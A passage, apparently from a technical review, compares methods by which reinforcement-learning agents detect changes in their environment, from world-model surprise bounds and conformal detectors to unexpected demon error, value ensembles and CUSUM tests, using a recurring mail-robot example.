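The KL bound did worst on a four-legged robot with greater damping in its joints. The bound took about 90 steps to detect the smaller increase in damping and 113 to detect the larger, with AUCs of 0.512 and 0.507. Its scores therefore gave almost no information about the change, and RIQN did no better.

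PP-MARE, a simpler method that uses the same world model, sometimes outperformed the KL bound. It compares the model's predicted image pixel by pixel with the one the model reconstructs after the correction, and it needs a tuned threshold. In Boxing, it detected the disabled arm after 22.5 steps, compared with 52.6 for the KL bound, although its AUC was lower (0.605 against 0.708).

The comparison with RIQN calls for caution. Danesh and Fern built RIQN for observations of 4 to 28 numbers, so it may be poorly suited to images. The bound's performance also depends on the type of world model. On three changes to Freeway, a version with a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) took between 2.8 and 13.4 steps to detect them, while DreamerV2 took almost none.

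Zollicoffer and colleagues also checked whether the policy alone could be used to detect surprise. They measured the policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours one. Entropy was only weakly related to the model's surprise, whether or not there had been a change. The policy could favour one action just as strongly in a strange situation as in a familiar one, so its entropy would not have been a good substitute for the model's surprise.

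### A guaranteed rate of detection

When safety matters, an engineer may want a detector with a known error rate, not just good test results. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide one for a model-free actor-critic policy. It defines a transition as abnormal if its probability differs from its probability in training.

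The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. These five receive both the current state and the next state, so they learn to reconstruct transitions that were common under the policy during training. An unfamiliar transition should produce a large reconstruction error.

The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, which ranks new errors against errors from normal operation. They run the policy in the training environment, sort the resulting errors from smallest to largest and choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The threshold is the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. An alarm goes off only if the errors of all five networks exceed it. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees detection of a fraction $1-\delta$ of abnormal transitions, but acknowledge that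 a high guaranteed rate also means many false alarms.

The false alarm rate can be very high. With $\delta = 0.05$, only 5% of normal errors lie below the threshold, so any one network would flag 95% of normal transitions. If the errors of the five networks were independent, all five would still exceed the threshold on $0.95^5$, or 77%, of normal steps. The guarantee also seems to need an assumption about the changes, such as that abnormal transitions generally produce larger errors than normal ones, because the threshold comes entirely from normal data. A change that made transitions easier to reconstruct could go undetected.

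A related difficulty arises in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies a conformal threshold to a world model's uncertainty to flag failures of a real two-armed robot in real time. Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, meaning data whose order does not affect their probability. The paper acknowledges that its data violate this condition. The problem is probably common in robotics, because successive steps of a robot's movement depend on one another.

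Prashant and colleagues' detector is still useful for scoring transitions. They tested it on 2,000 episodes in each of four environments. Half the episodes were unchanged, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as different gravity. The table gives AUCs for detecting the disturbances and altered physics together. PEDM, the main competing method, is an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the smallest error among the networks' sampled predictions.

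| Environment | Five autoencoders | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 |

The new detector did better in all four environments, but an AUC of 0.75 means a normal transition gets a higher anomaly score than an abnormal one a quarter of the time. DEXTER, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in each sensor's recent history, detected disturbed actions better than the new detector in every environment except LunarLander.

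### Predicting forwards and backwards

A large prediction error is ambiguous, because some normal transitions are simply hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this ambiguity with a second model that works backwards. The forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reverse model $q_r$ starts from the next state and the action and estimates where the agent came from. Their detector, ACTI, computes

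$$i_t = \ln q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) - \ln q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, both terms should fall and the difference between them should stay about the same. ACTI then measures how far the difference is from its normal value at that point in an episode, divides this deviation by the normal spread, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

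The researchers compared 15 detectors in six environments, from LunarLander to a simulated humanoid, with ten separately trained policies in each. All the policies came from the model-free methods DQN and TD3. The main comparison used four kinds of fault: noisy sensors, missing sensor readings, a sudden shift in the observations and a stuck actuator.

They also corrected a flaw in earlier tests. A model's errors often rise during a normal episode, so a detector can seem to detect a change when it is only responding to the passage of time. When they marked an imaginary fault in normal episodes, 8 of the 15 detectors seemed to detect it. They therefore compared each score after a fault with the score at the same step of a matching normal episode. Danesh and Fern's AUCs may be somewhat too high because they compare steps within one episode.

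ACTI had the highest average AUC, 0.958, while PEDM had 0.917. The gap was largest for the mildest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. With thresholds that let about 5% of normal steps trigger an alarm, ACTI took 11.1 steps to detect a fault and PEDM took 12.5, but this difference was not statistically significant. ACTI was about 127 times faster to run.

But the backward model did not help. A version with only the forward model and otherwise the same processing had an AUC not significantly different from ACTI's, and it detected faults 2.2 steps sooner. The researchers recommend this simpler version. Most of the benefit came from ordinary details of how the detector handled its errors. Comparing each score with its normal value at the same point in an episode shortened the delay by about 16 steps. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUC by 0.040 but lengthened the delay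 by about 4 steps. Including the action raised the AUC by only 0.010 but shortened the delay by about 6 steps.

CUSUM did poorly in this comparison, with an AUC of 0.740 and an average delay of 182.5 steps. This version added up how far each sensor reading was from its normal average rather than from a prediction. A stuck actuator can leave every reading within its usual range while making the next reading wrong for the action the policy has just chosen. Deviations from the average may then not reflect the fault, and adding them up over time would not help detect it.

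None of the 15 detectors used rewards. When the researchers altered only the rewards, the scores of the detectors that monitored transitions did not change, while a separate CUSUM test on the rewards detected the larger alterations well, with an AUC of up to 0.96. An agent that has to detect changes in both transitions and rewards therefore needs both a state predictor and a reward monitor.

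## When does an agent with a model still miss the event?

The detectors that raised an alarm within a few steps mostly worked under favourable conditions. Their models predicted observations, the changes affected things the agent met on its usual path, and most faults began at full strength. Danesh and Fern also left out changes that made the policy fail immediately. Without these conditions, an agent with a learned model can still miss the event.

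### A model that predicts only what matters for reward

MuZero is a model-based agent that plans by searching ahead through a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that knew the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. Yet its model never learns to predict the next image. It turns the current observation into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers, and updates that hidden state for each action it considers. From each hidden state it predicts the immediate reward, the value and the policy. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

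$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[\,\ell^r(u_{t+k},\,r_t^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k},\,v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\,p_t^k)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r_t^k$, $v_t^k$ and $p_t^k$ are the model's predictions of reward, value and policy $k$ steps ahead, with $K = 5$. The three terms compare these, in order, with the reward received, $u$, a return $G$ estimated from play and search, and the policy $\pi$ produced by the search. No term requires the hidden state to match the true state, or to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation.

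Suppose the mail robot has a model of this kind. Before the robot leaves by the east door, its model predicts a reward of 0, followed by a state worth 10 in which the best action is "go on". An alarm could compare these predictions with the reward the robot receives and the value and policy it computes on arrival.

| What happens at the east door | Q-learning's error | Reward mismatch | Value mismatch | Policy mismatch |
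|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, as usual | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Room C | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| An unexpected hall, worth 10, where the robot must turn left | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A clerk takes the post for a reward of 9, and the run ends | 0 | +9 | −10 | – |

MuZero's separate predictions would reveal the hall and the clerk, which Q-learning's error does not reveal. But the arrival in room C, the original example of a missed event, still produces no mismatch.

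The model might even have the wrong idea of where the door leads. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they produce the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. For the east door, with $p_B$ and $p_C$ as the probabilities of rooms B and C, the update is

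$$0 + 0.9\,(10\,p_B + 10\,p_C) = 9$$

The answer is 9 no matter how the model divides the probability between the two rooms, so a model that gave room C a probability of 0.99 would plan just as well as one that gave it 0.01. But the first model would assign a surprisal of 0.01 nats to the strange arrival and 4.6 nats to the normal one, so an alarm based on its surprisal would go off for the normal arrival and miss the strange one.

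A second task can rule out the wrong model. Suppose the robot also waters plants in the courtyard, and for this task room C is worth 10 and room B nothing. The update is now $9p_C$. If the true probability of room C is 0.01, only a model with that probability gives the correct answer of 0.09. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the policies and functions become more varied. In a world with four states and two actions, two policies that always choose different actions and four linearly independent functions (none of them a weighted sum of the others) rule out all transition probabilities except the true ones.

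An agent with one task may never face such variety. The same group's later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), shows that several different models can match the true values of every possible policy. If "go on" is the only move from rooms B and C, both are worth 10 under every policy, so a model can divide the probability between them in any way and still match those values. The paper presents this freedom as an advantage, because every such model leads to an optimal policy. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper limit on the error in these values. MuZero's insensitivity to room C therefore follows from its training objective, and longer training would not necessarily remove it.

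The robot could also compare the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the next image, but in MuZero the two may differ even when nothing has changed, because training does not push them to agree. EfficientZero, a successor described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a term to the training objective that penalises the squared difference between them. This makes the comparison more useful, but only if the network gives rooms B and C different hidden states.

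Random outcomes also make detection harder. The original MuZero model predicts a single next hidden state instead of a probability distribution over next states. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that when a model predicts probabilities, MuZero's type of objective favours models with too little variation, even if they get the values wrong, and proposes a corrected objective. Without such a correction, a detector could mistake ordinary variation for a change, because the model predicts less variation than there is.

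### A model that knows only where the policy has been

Models that predict observations can also miss an event, because they learn from the experience that the policy collects. Suppose the mail robot has always used the east door. Its counting model has only the four imaginary visits for the west door, so it gives every destination a probability of 1/4. On the robot's first trip through the west door, an ordinary arrival in the courtyard has a surprisal of 1.39 nats, and so would an arrival straight back in the mail room. The model cannot distinguish the two because it has no data on where the west door normally leads.

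Zollicoffer and colleagues found a similar problem in a MiniGrid task. The agent starts on the left and learns to pass through a door to reach a goal on the right. A well-trained agent has no reason to turn round on the far side, so its world model is rarely trained on views of the back of the door. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only transitions involving this fake goal as abnormal. The KL bound, the method that needs no tuned threshold, classified transitions with an accuracy of 0.49. PP-MARE scored 0.46 and RIQN 0.21.

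Many of the KL bound's errors came from flagging the back of the door, which was new to the model although the door had not changed. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the door, the bound stopped flagging it and accuracy rose to 0.91. They point out that the original alarm was correct in one sense, since the agent was seeing something it had not learned about. But the alarm would have led an operator looking for the broken goal to inspect a working door.

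The remedy worked because the researchers already knew which view was missing. A designer preparing for unknown changes does not know what will be missing. Wider exploration can fill some of the gaps, although an agent that seeks out surprise may get stuck on unpredictable noise.

MuZero's models have the same weakness, according to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. From a sample of states, they compared the model's predicted reward for every short action sequence with the actual reward. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and this pattern seemed to grow stronger with training. When they ran the search without the agent's learned preferences, planning with the model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

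An alarm based on the model's prediction errors would tend to go off whenever the agent did something unusual, even if the world hadn't changed, because the model would have little data on that behavior. An agent often behaves unusually after a real change, so the alarm would mix errors caused by the change with errors caused by the lack of data.

### A change that is too slow

A gradual change can keep every prediction error small. Suppose the mail robot drives at a constant speed while its speed sensor drifts upwards by 0.001 per step. The model predicts that each reading will equal the last. After 700 steps the sensor reads 0.7 too high, but the latest prediction is wrong by only 0.001, because it was based on a reading that already included the earlier drift.

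Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how fast a drift must be for a model's errors to reveal it. The agents were PPO policies for the HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each body, Hong trained a separate forward model on transitions collected by the finished policy. The model's error was the squared distance between the predicted next state and the observed one.

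Each run had 300 normal steps and then up to 700 steps in which Hong added a drift to the velocity readings. The linear drift was $\varepsilon t$ and the periodic drift was $\varepsilon \sin(2\pi t/100)$, where $t$ is counted from the start of the drift and $\varepsilon$ is its intensity. Hong tried 16 intensities from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings. Three kinds of detector monitored the errors. One compared a running average with its normal range, another tested for a rise in variance, and the third checked whether errors exceeded a high percentile of normal ones.

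With linear drift, the detection rate rose steeply from near 0% to near 100% as the intensity increased. The threshold intensity depended on the body and the detector's settings. The last column of the table shows how large a drift at the threshold would become by the end of a full run, although Hopper usually fell before then.

| Body | Model's normal error | Threshold intensity | Drift after 700 steps |
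|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |

A more accurate model did not lower the threshold. Hopper's model had by far the smallest normal error, yet Hopper had the highest thresholds. When Hong enlarged the networks from 128 to 1,024 units per layer, HalfCheetah's normal error fell from 0.254 to 0.145, but the detection rates stayed essentially the same. Hong's explanation is that the main detector divides each error by its normal spread, so a smaller normal error makes no difference. This can be right only if the extra error caused by the drift shrinks by the same proportion, because an extra error of the same size would stand out more against the smaller spread.

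### Is periodic drift undetectable?

In Hong's experiments, no detector responded to periodic drift on any of the four bodies, even at the highest intensity. Hong claims that no monitor of prediction errors can detect this kind of drift, because the positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. But the errors are squared, so a deviation of −0.5 should tend to raise them just as a deviation of +0.5 does.

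The comparison also changes the drift's size, not just its shape. Over 700 steps, a linear drift grows to 700 times its intensity setting, or 7 at an intensity of 0.01, while a periodic drift never exceeds the setting. Hong reports that at an intensity of 0.01, the linear drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's error signal to 201.6 times its normal level, while the periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. A gap that large is unsurprising given the 700-fold difference in peak drift.

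The shape of the drift may matter as well as its size. The strongest periodic drift peaked at 0.5, while a linear drift at HalfCheetah's lowest threshold reaches only 0.21 by the end of a run. But it is odd that the detectors reportedly never responded to periodic drift. On Walker2d, they went off in 12% to 44% of runs with the weakest linear drift, and Hong counts these as false alarms. If they were, the same detectors should also have gone off fairly often during periodic drift. Some of these alarms may instead have been real detections, since even the weakest linear drift grows to 0.07. A run with no drift would have helped to settle this.

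A better test keeps the size of a disturbance constant and changes only its pattern. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* does this with random noise. In its simplest test, the observation is only noise. At first each value is independent of the one before, but then successive values become correlated, so high readings tend to follow high readings. PEDM, the ensemble of one-step models, had an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. DEXTER, which looks for patterns in recent sensor readings, scored 0.89. With a cumulative sum test added, DEXTER took about 20 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM reached the 200-step limit without raising one.

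PEDM failed because its one-step errors depended on the size of the noise, which did not change. The original noise was unpredictable, so the best a model could do was to predict its average. The one-step errors therefore did not show the pattern that was still in the observations.

One-step models can sometimes detect such changes. When the researchers added correlated noise to the readings of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM averaged 0.84 for noise correlated from one step to the next, but about 0.50 when the correlation skipped a step. None of this noise was a sine wave, so these results don't directly test Hong's claim. But they suggest that a designer worried about periodic drift should monitor the readings over a longer period before concluding that it is undetectable.

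The same paper found that the size of a change affects which detector works better. In CartPole, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.0 for severe changes, such as a strong sideways force, but only between 0.59 and 0.82 for minor ones. DEXTER did better than PEDM on four of the five minor changes and worse on all five severe ones. The researchers suggest combining the two detectors.

### An alarm that comes too late

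Even a detectable change can cause a failure before the alarm. Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls easily, fell on average 25 steps after a drift began at an intensity of 0.05. None of Hong's detectors went off in time, and Hong estimates that they needed about 50 steps of data after the start of the drift. At much higher intensities, the errors were large enough to set off the alarm before the fall, and at lower ones Hopper sometimes stayed up long enough for detection. In between, the drift was strong enough to topple the robot but too weak to set off an alarm quickly.

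Hopper fell in about half of the runs even when the drift was close to zero, so drift did not cause every fall. It fell in more than 99% of runs under nearly all the stronger drifts, which suggests that drift caused many of those falls. The experiment shows that these detectors were too slow, but it doesn't establish Hong's claim that this kind of failure is impossible to monitor from inside the agent. Some detectors needed only 11 to 13 steps on average in other tasks with different faults, but it is an open question whether they could have caught Hopper's drift within 25 steps.

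An alarm can also be late because of a cautious threshold. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues monitored a DQN agent in LunarLander while the lander's movements became gradually more exaggerated over 200 steps. PEDM separated altered steps from normal ones better than the other seven detectors, with an AUC of 0.869. Yet its alarm took an average of 326 steps, with runs that had no alarm counted as the maximum of 334. A detector based on patterns in recent readings had a lower AUC, 0.799, but took only 81 steps.

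PEDM still took 297 steps to detect the same exaggeration when it began at full strength, although its AUC rose to 0.927, so the slowness of the change was not the main reason for the delay. PEDM's threshold was the highest score it had produced on a set of normal transitions. This kept false alarms rare, but most abnormal scores also fell below the threshold.

### When having a model helps

A large prediction error does not necessarily mean that the agent is in danger. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* assumes that a policy is uncertain wherever the world model's error is high, because both learned from the same data. This is plausible for unfamiliar situations, but the size of an error may be a poor guide to its consequences. In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) applied ten kinds of visual and timing faults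 to a planner that used a world model, and tracked their effects on the same 50 tasks. Some faults greatly changed the model's internal representation but had less effect on later stages, while others caused a smaller initial change that persisted through the predictions and plans to the physical outcome.

A model is most useful for detection when it predicts the feature that changes and has learned how that feature normally behaves in the same situation. The change must also push the prediction errors outside their normal range, or leave a pattern that a detector can pick up over time. The agent must then have enough time to respond after the alarm.

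A sudden rattle in the mail robot's wheel could meet all these conditions if the model predicts sounds and has learned from many quiet trips. But if the rattle grew louder over several weeks, the model might never raise an alarm, especially if it kept learning and began to predict the noise.

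## Can surprise be measured without a model of the environment?

DEXTER, the detector that looks for patterns in recent sensor readings, predicts nothing, which suggests that some agents can register surprise without a world model. Other methods stay closer to Q-learning and use its reward errors, value estimates or past experience. *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) quotes an earlier paper that takes the opposite view: "Surprise requires an internal world model that formulates an expectation about the future".

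### Learning faster after large errors

In 1980 the psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals learn faster about a cue if it has recently been followed by unexpected outcomes. In the version given by *Sex difference in the weighting of expected uncertainty under chronic stress*, the learner keeps a running average of the size of its errors, called the associability $S$, and uses it to set the learning rate:

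$$S_{t+1} = (1-\mu)\,S_t + \mu\,|\delta_t|, \qquad \alpha_{t+1} = \kappa\, S_{t+1}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the reward prediction error, $\mu$ sets how quickly the average follows recent errors, and $\kappa$ converts the average into a learning rate.

Suppose a path that has always given a reward of 10 stops giving it, with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.05$. The associability starts at 0 because the path has been perfectly predictable. The first missing reward gives an error of −10, which leaves the path's value at 10 but raises the associability to 3. On the next three visits the learning rate is 0.15, 0.26 and 0.31, and the value falls to 8.5, 6.3 and 4.4. The agent would therefore switch to a path worth 6 after four visits. If the rewards had resumed after the first miss, the value would not have changed.

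Some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* reports that large reward errors of either sign raised participants' learning rates. But the timing may differ from Pearce and Hall's rule, in which an error affects the learning rate only on later trials. *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults* (Koch, Zika and colleagues, 2024) found that learning rates in 102 people depended on the size of the current error, not the running average of past errors, although people varied a good deal.

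The rule can signal a change when there is none and miss an unusual payment. The machine that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability gives an error of magnitude 10 on every press, so its associability stays at 10 and its learning rate at 0.5, although nothing has changed. When the machine pays 10 for the first time, the error is 0 and the associability falls, so the machine appears more predictable after its most unusual payment so far.

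An agent can avoid the false alarms by comparing its prediction errors with their usual spread. *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans* finds that people benefit from a similar adjustment.

### Unexpected demon error

Adam White, Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton turned this comparison into a measure of surprise for robots in a 2014 workshop paper. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, gives a fuller account. A "demon" is a small learner that makes one prediction, and its unexpected demon error (UDE) is

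$$\text{UDE}_t = \left|\frac{\bar{\delta}_t}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}[\delta]} + \epsilon}\right|$$

The numerator is a moving average of the demon's recent signed temporal-difference errors. The denominator is the long-run standard deviation of those errors, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the demon predicts what the 0-or-20 machine will pay. Its errors are +10 and −10 in equal numbers, so their average stays near 0 and their standard deviation is 10. Now the machine breaks and pays 0 every time. Each error is about −10, which is an ordinary size for this machine, so an alarm based on single errors would not respond. But the errors no longer cancel. If each new error has a weight of 0.01 in the moving average and the demon's learning rate is 0.001, the UDE passes 0.2 after 23 presses. (White also sets the first of these numbers at ten times the second.)

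The averaging makes the measure insensitive to single events. One error five times the usual size would raise the UDE by only 0.05. White intended this, so that the measure would respond to sustained errors and ignore stray ones. The measure also misses changes that leave the average unchanged. If the machine started to pay exactly 10 every time, every error would be 0 and the UDE would stay low.

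The UDE also falls again after a change, once the demon has learned the new conditions or the large errors have lasted long enough to raise the standard deviation. An agent that checks it too late may miss the change.

### Predicting signals other than reward

A demon doesn't have to predict reward. White uses general value functions, which apply the mathematics of value estimates to any signal $Z$ that the robot can measure, such as light, battery current or contact with a wall. The error has the same form as before:

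$$\delta_t = Z_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The designer chooses the signal, the discount factor (which can vary with the state) and the policy that the prediction is about. The robot need not be following that policy, so a demon can learn what would happen if the robot kept turning, even while the robot mostly drives forward. The computation is fast enough to run at a large scale. One of White's robots updated 2,500 predictions in 91 milliseconds, within its 100-millisecond control cycle.

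In one recording, a demon had spent over an hour learning to predict light readings as the robot drove past a lamp. When the robot stalled in front of the lamp, the reading stayed at its maximum instead of falling as usual. The demon's UDE rose sharply and stayed high until the prediction began to adapt.

White also tested whether a robot could act on the measure. A small wheeled robot had two demons. One predicted how soon the robot would bump into something if it drove forward, and the other predicted how much battery current it would draw if it kept turning on the spot. After the demons had learned for several minutes, White paused the robot and put a five-pound weight in its cargo bay. When the robot next turned, the battery demon's UDE rose sharply, while the bump demon's hardly changed. A simple rule kept the robot turning until the battery demon's UDE fell below 0.2, after which the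 robot resumed its normal behaviour. The UDE soon spiked again, at current readings for which the demon's prediction was still wrong, and the robot turned again.

The weight did not stop the robot from reaching its commanded speed when driving forward, so an agent rewarded only for forward speed would have had no reward error. The separate demons also gave some indication of what had changed, which a single reward error cannot do.

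The experiment is a limited test of detection. White repeated it several times but shows only one run, gives no false alarm rate, and chose the threshold of 0.2 by trial and error. Ady and Pilarski, in *Parameter Screening for Curious Reinforcement Learner Motivated by Unexpected Error*, later examined eight settings of an agent driven by this measure, because it was unknown how they would affect the agent's behaviour.

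### Do many predictions amount to a model?

A general value function can give a transition probability if its signal is chosen suitably. Suppose a demon's signal is 1 if the mail robot's next room is room C and 0 otherwise, and its discount factor is 0. The correct prediction for the east door is then the probability that the door leads to room C. If the demon has learned a value of 0.01 and the robot arrives in room C, the error is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which equals the state prediction error.

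One such demon for each room would reproduce the counting model, even though demons learn with the same kind of update as Q-learning. With a discount factor above 0, they would form a successor representation, which also registers the unexpected room.

White's robot is better described as having a partial model than as model-free, because it learns to predict observations, and a model-free agent by definition does not learn to predict states or observations. The model covers only the signals that someone chose. Each of its predictions about light and battery current gives the expected discounted total of one signal under one policy. The robot could not use its battery prediction to predict the next camera image or plan a route.

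The experiment therefore supports a narrower version of the claim. The robot could detect the weight because one of its predictions was about something the weight affected. It did not need a different learning rule or a simulation of its surroundings.

### Disagreement between value networks

Another method compares the values from several Q-networks trained from different starting weights, and adds no predictions about the environment. A single network's value does not show whether a state is new, but disagreement among several networks can. They tend to agree about states that appeared often in training, because training on the same data brought their values closer together. For other states, their values depend more on the starting weights.

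Suppose the mail robot has five such networks and enters room D for the first time. The networks estimate its value as 4, 9, 13, 6 and 18. The average is 10, so the reward prediction error on arriving through the east door is 0. But the standard deviation of the five values is 5, compared with almost 0 for room B.

This is a model-free way to detect something unusual, and it covers a case that an ordinary reward error handles only by luck. But it detects novelty, so it would miss an arrival in the familiar room C through the east door. It would also miss the broken machine, because the robot has seen the machine many times.

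Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea in a grid of 12 by 4 squares divided by a wall. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. The test swapped the two halves, so the agent faced combinations of position and goal it had never met. The researchers compared two measures of uncertainty: how much the estimates differed within ensembles of ten value estimates, each trained on a random part of the data, and how much one network's output varied when random units were switched off, a method called dropout. Throughout training, the ensemble estimates differed more in the swapped grid than in the familiar one, but the variation with dropout was sometimes larger in the familiar grid.

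In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) set the alarm threshold at the average disagreement on the training data plus one standard deviation. The ensembles again gave reliable results, and did better when the environment had changed more. But if disagreement followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 16% of the training data. The tests also used only deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. In a random environment, the detector would have to distinguish disagreement caused by a lack of data from the effects of chance.

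Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much more varied results when they altered physical properties such as gravity and pole length in two balancing tasks. The table gives each method's best AUC on any altered version of the task. DropConnect resembles dropout but switches off connections instead of units.

| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | DropConnect |
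|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.993 | 0.780 | 0.992 |
| Pendulum | 0.619 | 0.727 | 0.726 |

These figures overstate how well all three methods perform, because they are the best of many results. For example, the ensemble reached 0.993 on CartPole with a pole four times its normal length, but 0.833 when gravity was ten times as strong. The researchers also tested only versions in which the trained agent failed. Even so, the ensemble's best result on Pendulum was not far above chance.

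Later work has mostly used other signals. In *DEEDEE* (2025), Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues review the field and credit Sedlmeier and colleagues with the first practical detector for reinforcement learning, but the newer detectors they describe use predicted transitions or patterns in observations, not values. OOD-RL-Bench, the 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, includes a detector that measures disagreement within an ensemble, but the ensemble's networks predict the next state, so the results cannot show whether disagreement about values would be enough.

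### Learning the distribution of returns

Q-learning stores only the average return. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2017, learns how probable each possible return is. For the 0-or-20 machine, a Q-learner stores the number 10, while a distributional learner stores a probability of about one half for 0, about one half for 20 and very little for anything between.

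This is enough to detect the first payment of 10, which has a high surprisal even though its reward prediction error is 0. The same is true of two drops of juice for the macaques that sometimes received them, because two drops was the average amount but also the rarest. Detecting these events involves no prediction of the next state, so the strong form of the claim fails here too.

Koch and colleagues' experiment shows that the size of an error can be a very poor measure of rarity. Payments from one option clustered around two peaks 35 points apart, with 80% around the higher peak and 20% around the lower, each with a standard deviation of 5.55 points. The average payment was therefore 7 points below the higher peak. Relative to this average, a payment midway between the peaks gives an error of only −10.5, while a payment at the lower peak gives an error of −28, even though the midway payment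 is about 29 times rarer.

A distributional learner can also detect some unexpected arrivals before any reward comes. Suppose the east door opens onto a room containing the 0-or-20 machine. The room is worth 10 on average, so the reward prediction error is 0. But the predicted discounted return has changed from 9 with certainty to 0 or 18 with equal probability. A detector that compared the two distributions would respond immediately.

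A detector based on return distributions would not respond to room C, because rooms B and C both lead to a guaranteed reward of 10. It cannot distinguish between outcomes with the same distribution of returns. This is the same argument that ruled out a detector based on reward errors, with a distribution in place of a single number.

A mismatch between distributions can also be misleading. Suppose a north door leads to a discounted return of 0 or 18 with equal probability. In one building, the door always leads to the room with the machine. In another, it leads half the time to a room that always gives a reward of 20 and half the time to a room that never gives one. Both buildings contain all three rooms. Going through the door and arriving in the room that always gives 20 is routine in the second building and would be unprecedented in the first, yet the learned distributions are identical,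 so the robot cannot use them to tell which building it is in.

Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that this method has a different purpose from theirs. It describes how much returns vary, whereas an ensemble estimates how uncertain the learner is because it lacks data. In a new room, a distributional network may output a narrow but wrong distribution.

### Testing rewards for a change

An agent can also run a statistical test on its rewards instead of using its value estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) combine Q-learning with CUSUM, a test that adds up evidence over time, and apply CUSUM only to rewards. The agent first measures the average and spread of its normal rewards. It then keeps a running total that grows while rewards differ from that average, in the expected direction, by more than a set allowance.

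The method uses two thresholds. When the total passes the lower one, the agent suspects a change and switches to a policy that should reveal it more quickly. If the total then returns to normal, the agent resumes its usual policy. If the total passes the higher threshold, the agent declares a change, resets its Q-values and learns again.

The test case was a simulated warehouse that holds up to five items. The agent decides each morning how many to order, and the number of customers varies from day to day. Keeping the warehouse full was the best policy for detecting a change. The table gives the average number of days needed to detect a change in demand, with false alarm rates of about 1% or less.

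| Change in average daily demand | Keeping the warehouse full | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
| 3 to 1 | 49 | 165 |
| 2 to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| 2 to 3 | 63 | 344 |

A rise in demand is slow to show under the learned policy because the warehouse holds little stock when demand is low. With two items in stock, it sells two whether three customers come or five, and the reward is the same. Unsold items carry a daily charge, so the agent fills the warehouse to test demand only when there is already some evidence of a change. In the simulations, this earned more overall than using a single threshold and never testing demand.

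The agent does not learn a model of demand, but its designers supply much knowledge about the warehouse. They decide when learning has settled enough to measure normal rewards, and whether to test for a rise, a fall or both. They also choose the probing policy and reset the Q-values to suit the new level of demand. In an unfamiliar environment, the designers may not know which policy would expose a change.

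### Testing recorded transitions

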